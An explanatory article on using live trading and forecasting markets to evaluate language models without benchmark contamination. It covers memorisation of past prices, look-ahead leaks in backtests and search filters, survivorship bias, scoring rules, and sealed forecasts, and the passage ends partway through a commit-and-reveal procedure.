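# Live financial markets as a contamination-resistant test of AI reasoning

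## What is a live market test of AI?

A live market test is an evaluation in which an AI system trades in an open market, or forecasts events that have not happened yet, and evaluators record its decisions before anyone knows the outcome. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In one test, evaluators might give a model $10,000 and ask it every day which shares to hold. In another, they might ask for the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. The evaluators then have to wait for the outcome, and the method is appealing because the model cannot have memorised it.

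### Why fixed question sets wear out

Developers usually measure LLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public and LLMs are trained on vast amounts of public text, so the questions tend to end up in the training data. Researchers call it contamination when a model is trained on the answers to a test it later takes. A contaminated model can score well by recalling the answers, and the score alone doesn't show whether it did.

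*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a fairly direct way to catch this. The researchers took four public base models (models that continue text and have not been further trained as assistants), showed each one a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, down to a misspelling in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. Neither score is therefore ERNIE's true level, which nobody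 can recover from these benchmarks.

Commercial models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 software-repair tasks. Every frontier model OpenAI tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

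How much harm contamination does depends on whether a reader wants to know a model's absolute score or its rank. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 public models on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of the same questions. The two rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.997), and no model moved by more than three places. If all models have memorised a test to a similar degree, their scores rise together and their order stays the same. However, the 47 models are old, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Xiao and Cheng's argument covers only contamination that models share, while ERNIE looks like a case of uneven contamination.

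Writing new questions solves the problem only temporarily. A new mathematics problem already has an answer when someone writes it, and it starts to lose its value as a test once someone publishes it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, holds that static benchmarks "will always atrophy" as developers train new models. *FinDeepForecast* (2026) therefore distinguishes benchmarks that only refresh their questions from benchmarks whose answers nobody knows at test time.

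One compromise is to ask a model about past events that happened after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces an automated forecasting test, gives reasons to distrust this approach. Each new model has a later cutoff, so the questions go out of date. Stated cutoffs are also estimates, and later stages of training can add newer facts. Questions about the future avoid these problems because their answers cannot leak into any training data "by construction".

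### The case for markets

Questions about the future need not involve markets at all. The advocates of markets make a further claim, sometimes a grand one. Nof1, the company that ran a trading contest between LLMs called Alpha Arena, wrote in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that training data quickly absorbs static tests, and that the way forward is to test decisions in real, competitive environments. Its founder Jay Azhang went further in a remark that Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* quotes: "Markets are the ultimate test of intelligence." At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a speaker from the trading firm Susquehanna used almost the same slogan. Nazari (2025), in *Financial Markets*, argued that markets reward systems that adapt, and expose how rarely models generalise when conditions change. (Traders call a stretch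 of broadly stable market behaviour, such as a rally or a slow decline, a regime.)

Behind the slogans are some more modest arguments, and they don't all have the same strength.

Objective grading is probably the most solid of them. A share closes at some price and a prediction contract pays out or doesn't, so no one has to write an answer key. Answer keys are wrong more often than one might expect. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the software tasks that its model often failed, the engineers found material faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them.

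Markets also supply new material every day. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test that adds 20 events a day from prediction markets. By October 11, 2025, it had 1,367 resolved events, comprising 72,136 separate yes-or-no questions. However, 76% of the events were about sports, and many questions under one event resolve together.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) points out that ordinary benchmarks pose isolated problems, whereas a trader acts repeatedly, gets delayed and noisy feedback, and faces a world that changes regardless of what the trader does. *FutureEval* (2026), the AI benchmark of the forecasting platform Metaculus, lists information retrieval, world modelling and judgment under uncertainty as the abilities involved in forecasting.

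The last argument is specific to markets. A price already combines what other people know, so the model has a strong forecast to beat on every question. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this argument most. In its test, models trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Winning on a contract bought at $0.99 is almost no evidence of skill, because everyone expected the event. The paper treats winning on one bought at $0.20 as a sign that the model was right where the crowd was wrong. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because if the crowd's price is correct, a $0.20 contract still wins one time in five, and the model then makes its $0.80 profit by luck. Only a long run of such bets can distinguish skill from luck, and the length needed depends on the test's statistical power, which is the chance that a test of a given size detects a real difference of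 a given size.

### Trading tests and forecasting tests

Live market tests come in two families, which differ in what the model produces and how evaluators score it.

In a trading test, the model produces orders and the score is some measure of return. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a program that collects prices, indicators and news into a prompt, asks the LLM what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. This program is called the harness, and the same model can get quite different results with different harnesses. In LiveTradeBench, the model answers with the percentage of the portfolio to hold in each asset. Suppose it has $10,000 and puts 50% into Apple and 30% into Coca-Cola, keeping the rest in cash. If Apple then rises 4% and Coca-Cola falls 1%, the portfolio gains $200 on Apple and loses $30 on Coca-Cola, for a return of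 1.7%.

Researchers can run the same procedure on old prices in a backtest, where a model trades past market data as if it were the present. Backtests are quick and repeatable, but they are open to look-ahead, which is the use of information that did not exist at the moment of the decision. A model that has memorized how Apple's shares moved in 2020 introduces look-ahead into a backtest of that year, even if the software has no faults.

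In a forecasting test, the model produces probabilities. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a central bank cuts rates in March and trade at $0.60. A buyer at that price breaks even on average if the chance of a cut is 60%. People who think a cut is more likely than that have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and people who think it is less likely have a reason to sell, which pushes it down. So one can read the price as a rough collective probability of 60%.

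Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance that the bank will cut rates, the market price implies 60%, and the bank cuts. Evaluators usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They average the score over all questions, and lower is better. Here the model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the price scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the bank had not cut, the model would have scored 0.64 and the price 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

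The families overlap because a model can also trade on its forecast. Here it would buy at $0.60 and either collect $1, a 67% profit, or lose its whole stake.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A forecaster who wants a good Brier score should report what it actually believes. Suppose it believes that the event has probability *p* and it reports *f*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *f*)²; otherwise the score is *f*². The score it should expect is therefore

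*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

= (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only *f*, which appears only in the first term of the second line. That term is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than *p* worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Some plausible scores lack it, such as the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. Under that score, a forecaster who believed 60% would expect 0.6 − 0.2*f* and would do best by forecasting 100%.

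Yang and colleagues illustrate the two terms with an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. If evaluators only count right and wrong answers, the two forecasters score the same, since both predict "yes" and are right 60% of the time. But Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. Her 0.24 is the *p*(1 − *p*) term, the randomness of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. Bob's extra 0.16 is the square of his 0.4 error.

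The same formula shows that the model's better score in the central bank example, 0.04 against the price's 0.16, could have been entirely luck. If the true chance of a cut had been 70%, the model at 80% and the price at 60% would have been equally far off, with an expected score of 0.22 each.

Brier scores and betting returns can also give conflicting results over many questions. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, about level with the market's 0.187. But when they bet $1 on each question, taking whichever side the model's forecast favoured at the market price, they got back about $0.94 per dollar. The Brier score is absolute, so a model gets credit for easy questions that the price also gets right, whereas betting makes money only if the model improves on the price.

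### Returns, exposure and alpha

Raw returns need even more care because they don't account for risk. Suppose an AI agent turns $10,000 into $11,600 in a year, a return of 16%. Short-term government debt paid 4% that year with practically no risk, so the agent earned 12 percentage points for taking risk. The volatility of its returns (their standard deviation, scaled to a year) was 20%. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility, which here is 12 / 20 = 0.6. An agent that earned the same 16% with half the volatility would have a Sharpe ratio of 1.2.

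The Sharpe ratio takes account of how bumpy the ride was. It doesn't identify where the money came from, and for a portfolio of shares much of it usually comes from the market as a whole. The part of a portfolio that moves with the market, or with a style such as growth stocks, is its exposure. Beta measures exposure to the market: a portfolio with a beta of 1.25 tends to move 1.25% when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the return left over after one accounts for exposures. If the market returned 12% in the agent's year and the agent's beta was 1.25, then

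alpha = (16 − 4) − 1.25 × (12 − 4) = 12 − 10 = 2 points.

Anyone could have earned ten of the agent's twelve points by borrowing a little and buying an index fund, which holds the whole market and requires no judgment about individual companies. The other two points may not reflect skill either. If the agent also favoured growth stocks in a year when they did well, and that added two points, its alpha is zero. The alpha an analyst finds depends on which exposures they subtract, and there is no agreed list.

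A test's choice of stocks can affect the results as much as anything the model does with them. Wang built a backtest around 56 large American companies. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. That lead of almost 23 points required no judgment. The list consists of companies that are large today, so it leaves out firms that have shrunk since 2020.

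### Why a market is hard to beat

Most professional investors fail to earn much alpha either. Economists' standard explanation is the efficient-market hypothesis, which in its simple form holds that prices reflect all available information, so nobody can beat the market consistently except by taking more risk. When a company announces better profits than expected, thousands of people and programs read the announcement, and the first to act push the price up before slower readers place their orders. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after headlines about good results and bet against shares after bad ones, trading at the next market opening after each headline. The headlines were accurate enough, but by the opening it was too late to profit from them, and the rule lost an average of 0.067% per trade over 458 trades in 2026.

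Taken literally, though, the hypothesis undermines itself. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that, because information costs money to gather, prices can't contain all of it. If they did, an investor who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research and nothing would put the information into prices. Grossman and Stiglitz instead proposed "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices only partially reflect what informed traders know, and the remaining errors are large enough to cover the cost of finding them.

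Suppose a proper analysis of a company costs $5,000, and a careful analyst can make $8,000 from errors in its share price. More analysts will study the company, and their trades will push the price closer to its right value until the profit shrinks to about $5,000. At that point, a competent analyst makes little more than the cost of the research. An LLM that can read the same documents for a few dollars might still profit, at least until enough other people run the same model.

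This makes any score against a market harder to interpret. Investors as a group own the whole market, so before costs their average return, weighted by the money they manage, is the market's return. An AI agent that matches this return has kept up with a field full of well-paid specialists, but its alpha is zero. Similarly, a model that uses news about the central bank to estimate a 60% probability, when the contract trades at $0.60, has matched the combined judgment of everyone who put money on the question. Its forecast has no edge over the price and gives no reason to bet.

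A model that copies the market price gets the same score as one that reaches the same forecast by reasoning, so an average result against the market may reflect considerable ability or none. Evaluators can compute a price-copying baseline, the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price it saw, but a tie with that baseline is still ambiguous. Hiding the price is more informative. When Yang and colleagues varied what their models could see on a sample of 100 events, the forecasts were best with both news and market data and worst with neither.

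## How does the future leak into tests on past markets?

In a valid backtest, a model sees only what a trader could have known at the time. *Time Travel is Cheating*, which introduces a live test called DeepFund, argues that backtests let LLMs "time travel" by drawing on later information from their training data. Such information can also leak in through the timestamps on news, the list of stocks and, in forecasting tests, the search engine or the questions themselves.

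### What models remember about old prices

The simplest way to test whether a model remembers a past market is to ask what happened in it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows of 2022, without giving it prices, news or other data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means one no better than chance. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Nobody could forecast stocks that well without data, so the model was recalling the moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so the true value may well be zero.

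Memorisation varies a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52 for 2022, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.24, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had 0.06. A backtest over 2022 could therefore inflate some models' scores more than others', which is worse for a ranking than contamination that all models share.

However, a model that remembers a market doesn't necessarily use that memory. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna for forecasts based on market data, adding the real company names didn't improve them. That was one task, and a model might use its memory more in another.

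Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, ran similar probes on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, using data from as far back as 1990. The table gives the average size of GPT-4o's errors when it recalled a figure from the date alone.

| Figure to recall | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 | 0.61% | 16.87% |
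| Monthly US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Month-end share price, largest fifth of companies | 11.29% | 27.32% |
| Month-end share price, smallest fifth of companies | 24.70% | 97.83% |

Recall was also better for recent years. From 2014 up to the cutoff, the error for the largest companies was only 3.16%. This is unfortunate because most LLM trading studies use large companies in recent years.

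In a backtest, the model usually sees recent prices as well. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the previous two closes of the S&P 500, its error after the cutoff shrank to 0.64%, not much above the 0.50% before the cutoff. The errors were close because an index rarely moves far in a day. But GPT-4o got the direction of the day's move right 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after it. A researcher who checked only the size of the errors could miss this leak, even though traders make money from the direction.

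### Why telling a model to forget doesn't work

A common precaution is to add an instruction such as "use only data before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, asked it for US economic growth in each quarter, and checked whether each answer was on the right side of 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. For quarters after its actual knowledge cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, although that figure comes from six quarters.

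In that run, the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the directions a developer gives a model. Repeating it in the user's message had more effect, with GPT-4o declining to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and getting 69% of the rest right.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the answers whether this apparent partial success is real. An instruction changes only the input text, not the facts that training stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A wrong answer may be a real forecast made without the later facts, or the model may have used those facts to imitate someone in 2010 who didn't know the answer. A right answer could come from skill or from recall. The answers therefore can't show what the model would have forecast if its training had ended in 2010. The same problem applies to further training that aims to make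 a model forget, unless someone can look inside the model and verify that the facts are gone.

The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a 2007 article about the housing market is optimistic. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might say yes, while one that has read about the 2008 crash might notice the warning signs and say no, even though the article contains nothing from the future. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a starker case, in which a model read companies' earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Switching to models trained only on earlier text helped, but prompting the model to ignore later knowledge did not. Hiding company names and dates is not a reliable fix either, because models can often work them out from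 the rest of the text.

### How much memory inflates a score

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tries to diagnose the bias rather than remove it. The obvious way to measure the bias is to compare a model's results before and after its cutoff. Ren and colleagues report that *Profit Mirage* made this comparison for LLM trading agents and found that their Sharpe ratios fell 51% to 62% after the cutoff.

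The comparison doesn't show that memory produced more than half of the earlier performance, because markets differ from one period to the next and a model also has a legitimate advantage close to its cutoff. If its training ended in June, what it knows about the world is more useful for forecasting July than December. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this advantage recency and show how easily it can be mistaken for memory. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. They then split the questions by date. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier ones, relative to a human crowd's forecasts, and the usual check would have wrongly flagged all four as contaminated. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out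 contamination either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and memory may have made up the difference.

Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff. Errors should rise only gradually as a model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date, but should jump if it had been relying on memorised outcomes, which stop at the cutoff. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one whose cutoff is too early for it to have seen any of the answers. Both methods worked on pairs of matched models in which the researchers had planted a leak in only one. On commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison.

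The jump method needs an accurate cutoff date, which is often missing. According to Ren and colleagues, an audit called HindsightBench found that the knowledge of models released in 2026 ended three to six months earlier than their vendors stated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example suggesting that a model can also know about events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, normally denied knowing about anything later. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

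Even a faint memory can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie model it as a pull towards the truth. Let *h* be the forecast that the model would honestly make, *y* the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* the fraction of the distance to the outcome that memory moves the forecast. The forecast becomes

(1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*,

which misses the outcome by (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*). The Brier score is the square of this, (1 − *w*)²(*h* − *y*)², so the fraction of the honest score that memory removes is

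1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would put the chance of an interest rate cut at 60%. If the central bank does cut, the model's Brier score is 0.16. A vague impression that rates fell around that time might move its forecast halfway to certainty (*w* = 0.5), to 80%, which would lower the score to 0.04. That is 75% of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer outright. With *w* = 0.3, it would still get 51%.

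The formula also implies that leaks matter most for events that surprised people, where the honest error (*h* − *y*)² is large, provided that the training data covered them well. In markets, those are the famous crashes and rallies, which also have a large effect on a trader's return. However, the formula assumes that memory pulls a forecast toward the true outcome, and leaves out that memories can also mislead a model.

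### News that arrives too early

A test harness can leak future information even to a model that has no memory of the period. For example, Wang tested a rule for trading on headlines about company results in two ways. When Wang traded at the next market opening after each headline, the rule lost 6.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one day's close to the next, as many backtests do, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade.

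Suppose a company publishes its results at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the market closes, and a database stores the headline and the 16:00 closing price under the same date. The backtest reads the headline, buys at the 16:00 price, and profits from the jump when the market reacts. Nobody could have made that trade, because the news wasn't out at 16:00.

In Wang's data, 178 headlines came out after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per trade in the calendar-date version and lost 8.3 when the rule had to wait for the next opening. If each headline led to one trade, the calendar-date version earned about 18,300 basis points from these trades. The rule earned only about 14,200 over all 444 trades, so the other trades must have lost money overall.

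This leak is worst for the news that people most want to trade on, because companies often announce results in the evening. About 39% of the headlines with new facts about earnings came out after the close, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings. Wang sorted the headlines into 22 groups by the type of news and whether it was good or bad. Five of the groups appeared to predict the next day's return when the test used calendar dates, but none did when it used publication times. For example, betting against a share after bad earnings news seemed to earn 0.79%, but only 0.08% remained by the next opening.

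Seeing news early improves an agent's returns in a backtest only if the backtest also executes its trades at prices from before the news. Wang gave LLM agents the evening's headlines before they made their decisions, but still executed their orders at the next opening. Their returns were no better, presumably because prices had already moved by then.

Figures can also change after publication. Paleka and colleagues point out that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A backtest of 2000 using such a database would show the model the corrected earnings, when investors at the time had only the false ones.

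These faults are hard to spot by reading code, but you can test for them. Wang's test replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether what the agent saw before that day has changed. It caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen days were days the agent made decisions.

### Stocks and periods chosen with hindsight

Survivorship bias arises when a test includes only companies that did well enough to survive. A clear example is Wang's list of 56 large companies, which returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. Nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would be today's giants, but an agent that picked stocks at random from this list would probably have beaten the index and looked skilled.

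The list also did better than the index fund in 2022, losing 12.4% while the fund lost 18.6%. In 2026, when the list was up to date, it returned 11.4%, slightly less than the fund's 12.1%. Three periods don't prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if hindsight produced the earlier advantage.

Older research on investment funds found smaller effects, with survivorship distorting annual returns by an estimated 0.1% to 0.9% (cited in Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*). Choosing only today's largest companies is a much stricter filter than leaving out funds that closed.

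Many tests of trading agents used even fewer stocks, over short periods. According to Li and colleagues, FinMem's test covered five stocks over six months, FinAgent's covered six stocks over six months, and TradingAgents' covered three stocks over three months. Tesla and Amazon, both already great successes, are popular choices. With tests this small, researchers can also try many versions of an agent on the same data and end up with one that worked by chance. This is called data snooping, and it can happen without any intent to mislead.

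Li and colleagues built a testing system called FINSABER to check the published results. They started with the period used in earlier studies, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published return on Tesla was 61.8%. In the new runs, FinMem made 19.9% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Both did much better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%.

A longer version of the test covered 2004 to 2024, or as much of that period as each stock had existed for. On Tesla, FinMem's Sharpe ratio was 0.64, about the same as the 0.63 from simply holding the stock. On Netflix, it was 0.29, compared with 0.62 from holding the stock. On Amazon and Microsoft too, holding the stock or following another simple strategy did at least as well as the LLM agents.

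These were still four famous winners, so Li and colleagues also drew stocks from historical lists of S&P 500 members, including companies that later left the stock market. The table shows the average results for five randomly chosen stocks per test window, 91 stocks in all.

| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

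Both agents did significantly worse than holding the stocks, and neither produced statistically significant alpha. FinAgent did better when the test used stocks that had recently risen, earning 14.0% a year compared with 9.9% for holding them. But its returns were uneven, and its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for holding the stocks.

The agents ran on models that are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The comparison between the tests is more likely to still apply, since the same agents looked good or bad depending on which stocks and years the test included.

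FINSABER doesn't remove memory either, because most of the 20 years it covers fall before GPT-4o's training cutoff. Li and colleagues argue that any memory would have helped the agents, which lost anyway. That is plausible but not certain. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5's reading of headlines led to better returns when company names were removed, even for years in its training data. Its general knowledge of the companies apparently hurt its readings more than its knowledge of the future helped.

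### Forecasting questions about the past

Researchers backtest forecasters too, using questions that have already resolved, such as whether a country joined NATO by a certain date. They ask the model to forecast the answer as if it were still unknown. Many systems let the model search the web, with a date filter meant to exclude pages published after the question opened.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google, with its date filter set to the day the question opened, and had an LLM grade each page for information from after that day. A third of the pages contained such information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a major clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer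 directly. With DuckDuckGo, these figures were 81% and 55%. The grades are approximate, since the LLM agreed exactly with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

One question, which opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. On the question about NATO, a page with a last-updated date of 2020 stated that Finland had joined in 2023, so checking page dates wouldn't have caught the leak. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, Google found a detailed timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war, which suggested that the answer was no.

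El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks by having the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Without search results, the model's Brier score was 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Seeing only clean pages barely changed the score, to 0.242, while seeing only pages with major clues or answers improved it to 0.108. This effect is probably an upper bound for ordinary backtests, because the researchers chose questions with known leaks, and a real system would see leaky pages mixed with clean ones.

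Paleka and colleagues describe a subtler leak in the ranking of search results. They searched for "wuhan" with the dates restricted to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even an authentic old page can leak information this way, because today's search rankings reflect what later turned out to be important. Throwing out pages with visible leaks doesn't solve this, and it can create a new bias. Before someone updated such a page, it may have pointed to the wrong outcome and misled a forecaster at the time, but the model in the backtest never sees it.

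The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues compare this to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could rule out a discovery in the next five years. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have done in 2026. A researcher who built a backtest in 2025 could include that question only because her death had already settled it. If a model can tell that it is being tested in 2025, it can deduce the answer without forecasting.

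Some published datasets have this flaw. One collection of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that collection were flawed in this way, as were at least 10% in another collection.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. The dataset's creators added altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting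 such patterns. Survivorship also affects which questions get written. If a company shuts down early in 2025, few people will later write a question about its revenue that autumn, although a forecaster in 2024 could easily have faced one.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. That rules out the questions about Sudan and the Queen, but it also leaves fewer questions, and there are often too few already.

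## What does running a test live prevent?

If evaluators record a model's decision before its outcome exists, the outcome cannot be in the model's training data, because all of that data predates the decision. This means nobody has to know the model's training cutoff or trust the developer's statement of it.

Because predictions are made before the outcomes occur, a live test also rules out most other leaks that spoil backtests. A search engine can't return a report of something that hasn't happened, and a database can't contain a correction that a company hasn't made. Organisers who fix their list of stocks in advance can't choose them by how they perform during the test.

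However, an outcome can exist well before an official source records it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tested LLM forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, found that the models recalled many of the outcomes, so selecting trials by the date their results were posted couldn't rule out recall. Similarly, a market contract on today's highest temperature in New York may still be trading at 6 p.m., when the hottest hour has usually passed, so a model that buys it may be using a reported temperature instead of forecasting. A careful test stops taking forecasts before the event begins, but that is hard for questions such as whether a minister will resign by December, since the minister could resign at any time.

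### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | What keeps the outcome out of training | What a reader still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of recent months | Training ended before the test period | The cutoff date and the dates on the news |
| Simulated trading on live prices | The outcome doesn't exist yet | The organiser's log and the assumed trades |
| Trading with real money | The outcome doesn't exist yet | The organiser's account of which runs took place |
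| Sealed forecasts | The outcome doesn't exist yet | That nobody knew the outcome at the deadline |

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, call their test contamination-free, although it is a backtest that replays the 82 trading days from March 3 to June 30, 2025. Each model starts with $100,000 and decides every morning how much stock to hold in each of 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index, using prices, company data and news from the previous 48 hours. Over three runs each, eight of the 13 models averaged more than the 0.4% return from holding equal amounts of all 20 stocks. The best earned 2.5%, but the test charged no trading costs, which could have eliminated much of that lead.

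StockBench uses prices from recent months so that the models it tests can't have memorised them. But GPT-5, one of those models, came out in August 2025, after the test period, so its developer could have trained it on data from those months. StockBench relies on stated training cutoffs to rule this out. Paleka and colleagues point out that only a model's release date is a firm limit on what its training data can contain.

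Independent measurements mostly support StockBench's choice of months. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers got much worse. The last such date was in January 2025 for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, December 2024 for Claude Sonnet 4, and July 2024 for DeepSeek-V3.1. StockBench included all four models, and all four dates fall before March 2025. But this method could miss a small amount of later knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about later events, and a model may know the answer to a question it declines.

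A replay of past markets can be contaminated if the model's stated training cutoff is earlier than its real one, though not if it is later. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's summary of its training data puts the cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about May 2025, while an audit of the model's behaviour estimated July. A replay of June 2025 would therefore seem to fall after the cutoff, but the model might have been trained on data from that month.

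Asking a model what it knows doesn't settle whether a test is contaminated. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested GPT-5 on economic and market data. For the period its knowledge demonstrably covered, it correctly answered 75% of the questions whose answers it said it didn't know. For the period after that, it got 33% right, close to the 27% expected from guessing.

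Leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the test helps, and starting after the release date is safer. But *HindsightBench* (2026) measured cutoffs for twelve models and found them spread over 22 months. If each model gets its own test period, the models trade under different market conditions. If they all share a period that is safe for the newest model, that period may be very short.

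A test that trades on live prices does not depend on training cutoffs. Yu and colleagues argue that this is the most faithful way to test LLM traders, and *AI-Trader* (2025) describes its own real-time test as free of contamination. Simulating the trades, though, means assuming that they would have gone through. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues ran some models with real money and others with simulated money. The exchanges often rejected the real orders because nobody would trade at that price, while the simulated orders always went through.

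Trading with real money creates a record of the trades that the exchange keeps and the organiser can't rewrite, but it adds no protection against contamination. Zhang and colleagues' software compared each account with the exchange's records after every round of decisions. Readers still depend on the organiser to publish all the accounts.

### How a forecaster can seal a forecast

A sealed forecast lets outsiders check the timing themselves. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses a procedure called commit and reveal. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers share so that nobody can quietly change an old entry. The procedure relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit changes the fingerprint completely, and in practice nobody can find other data with the same fingerprint.

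1. A program on the blockchain opens a round of about seven yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket.
2. The AI agent chooses its probabilities, say 80% for a rate cut. It combines them with the round's number and a long random secret, called a salt, and computes the hash.
3. It publishes only the hash before the deadline. This is the commitment.
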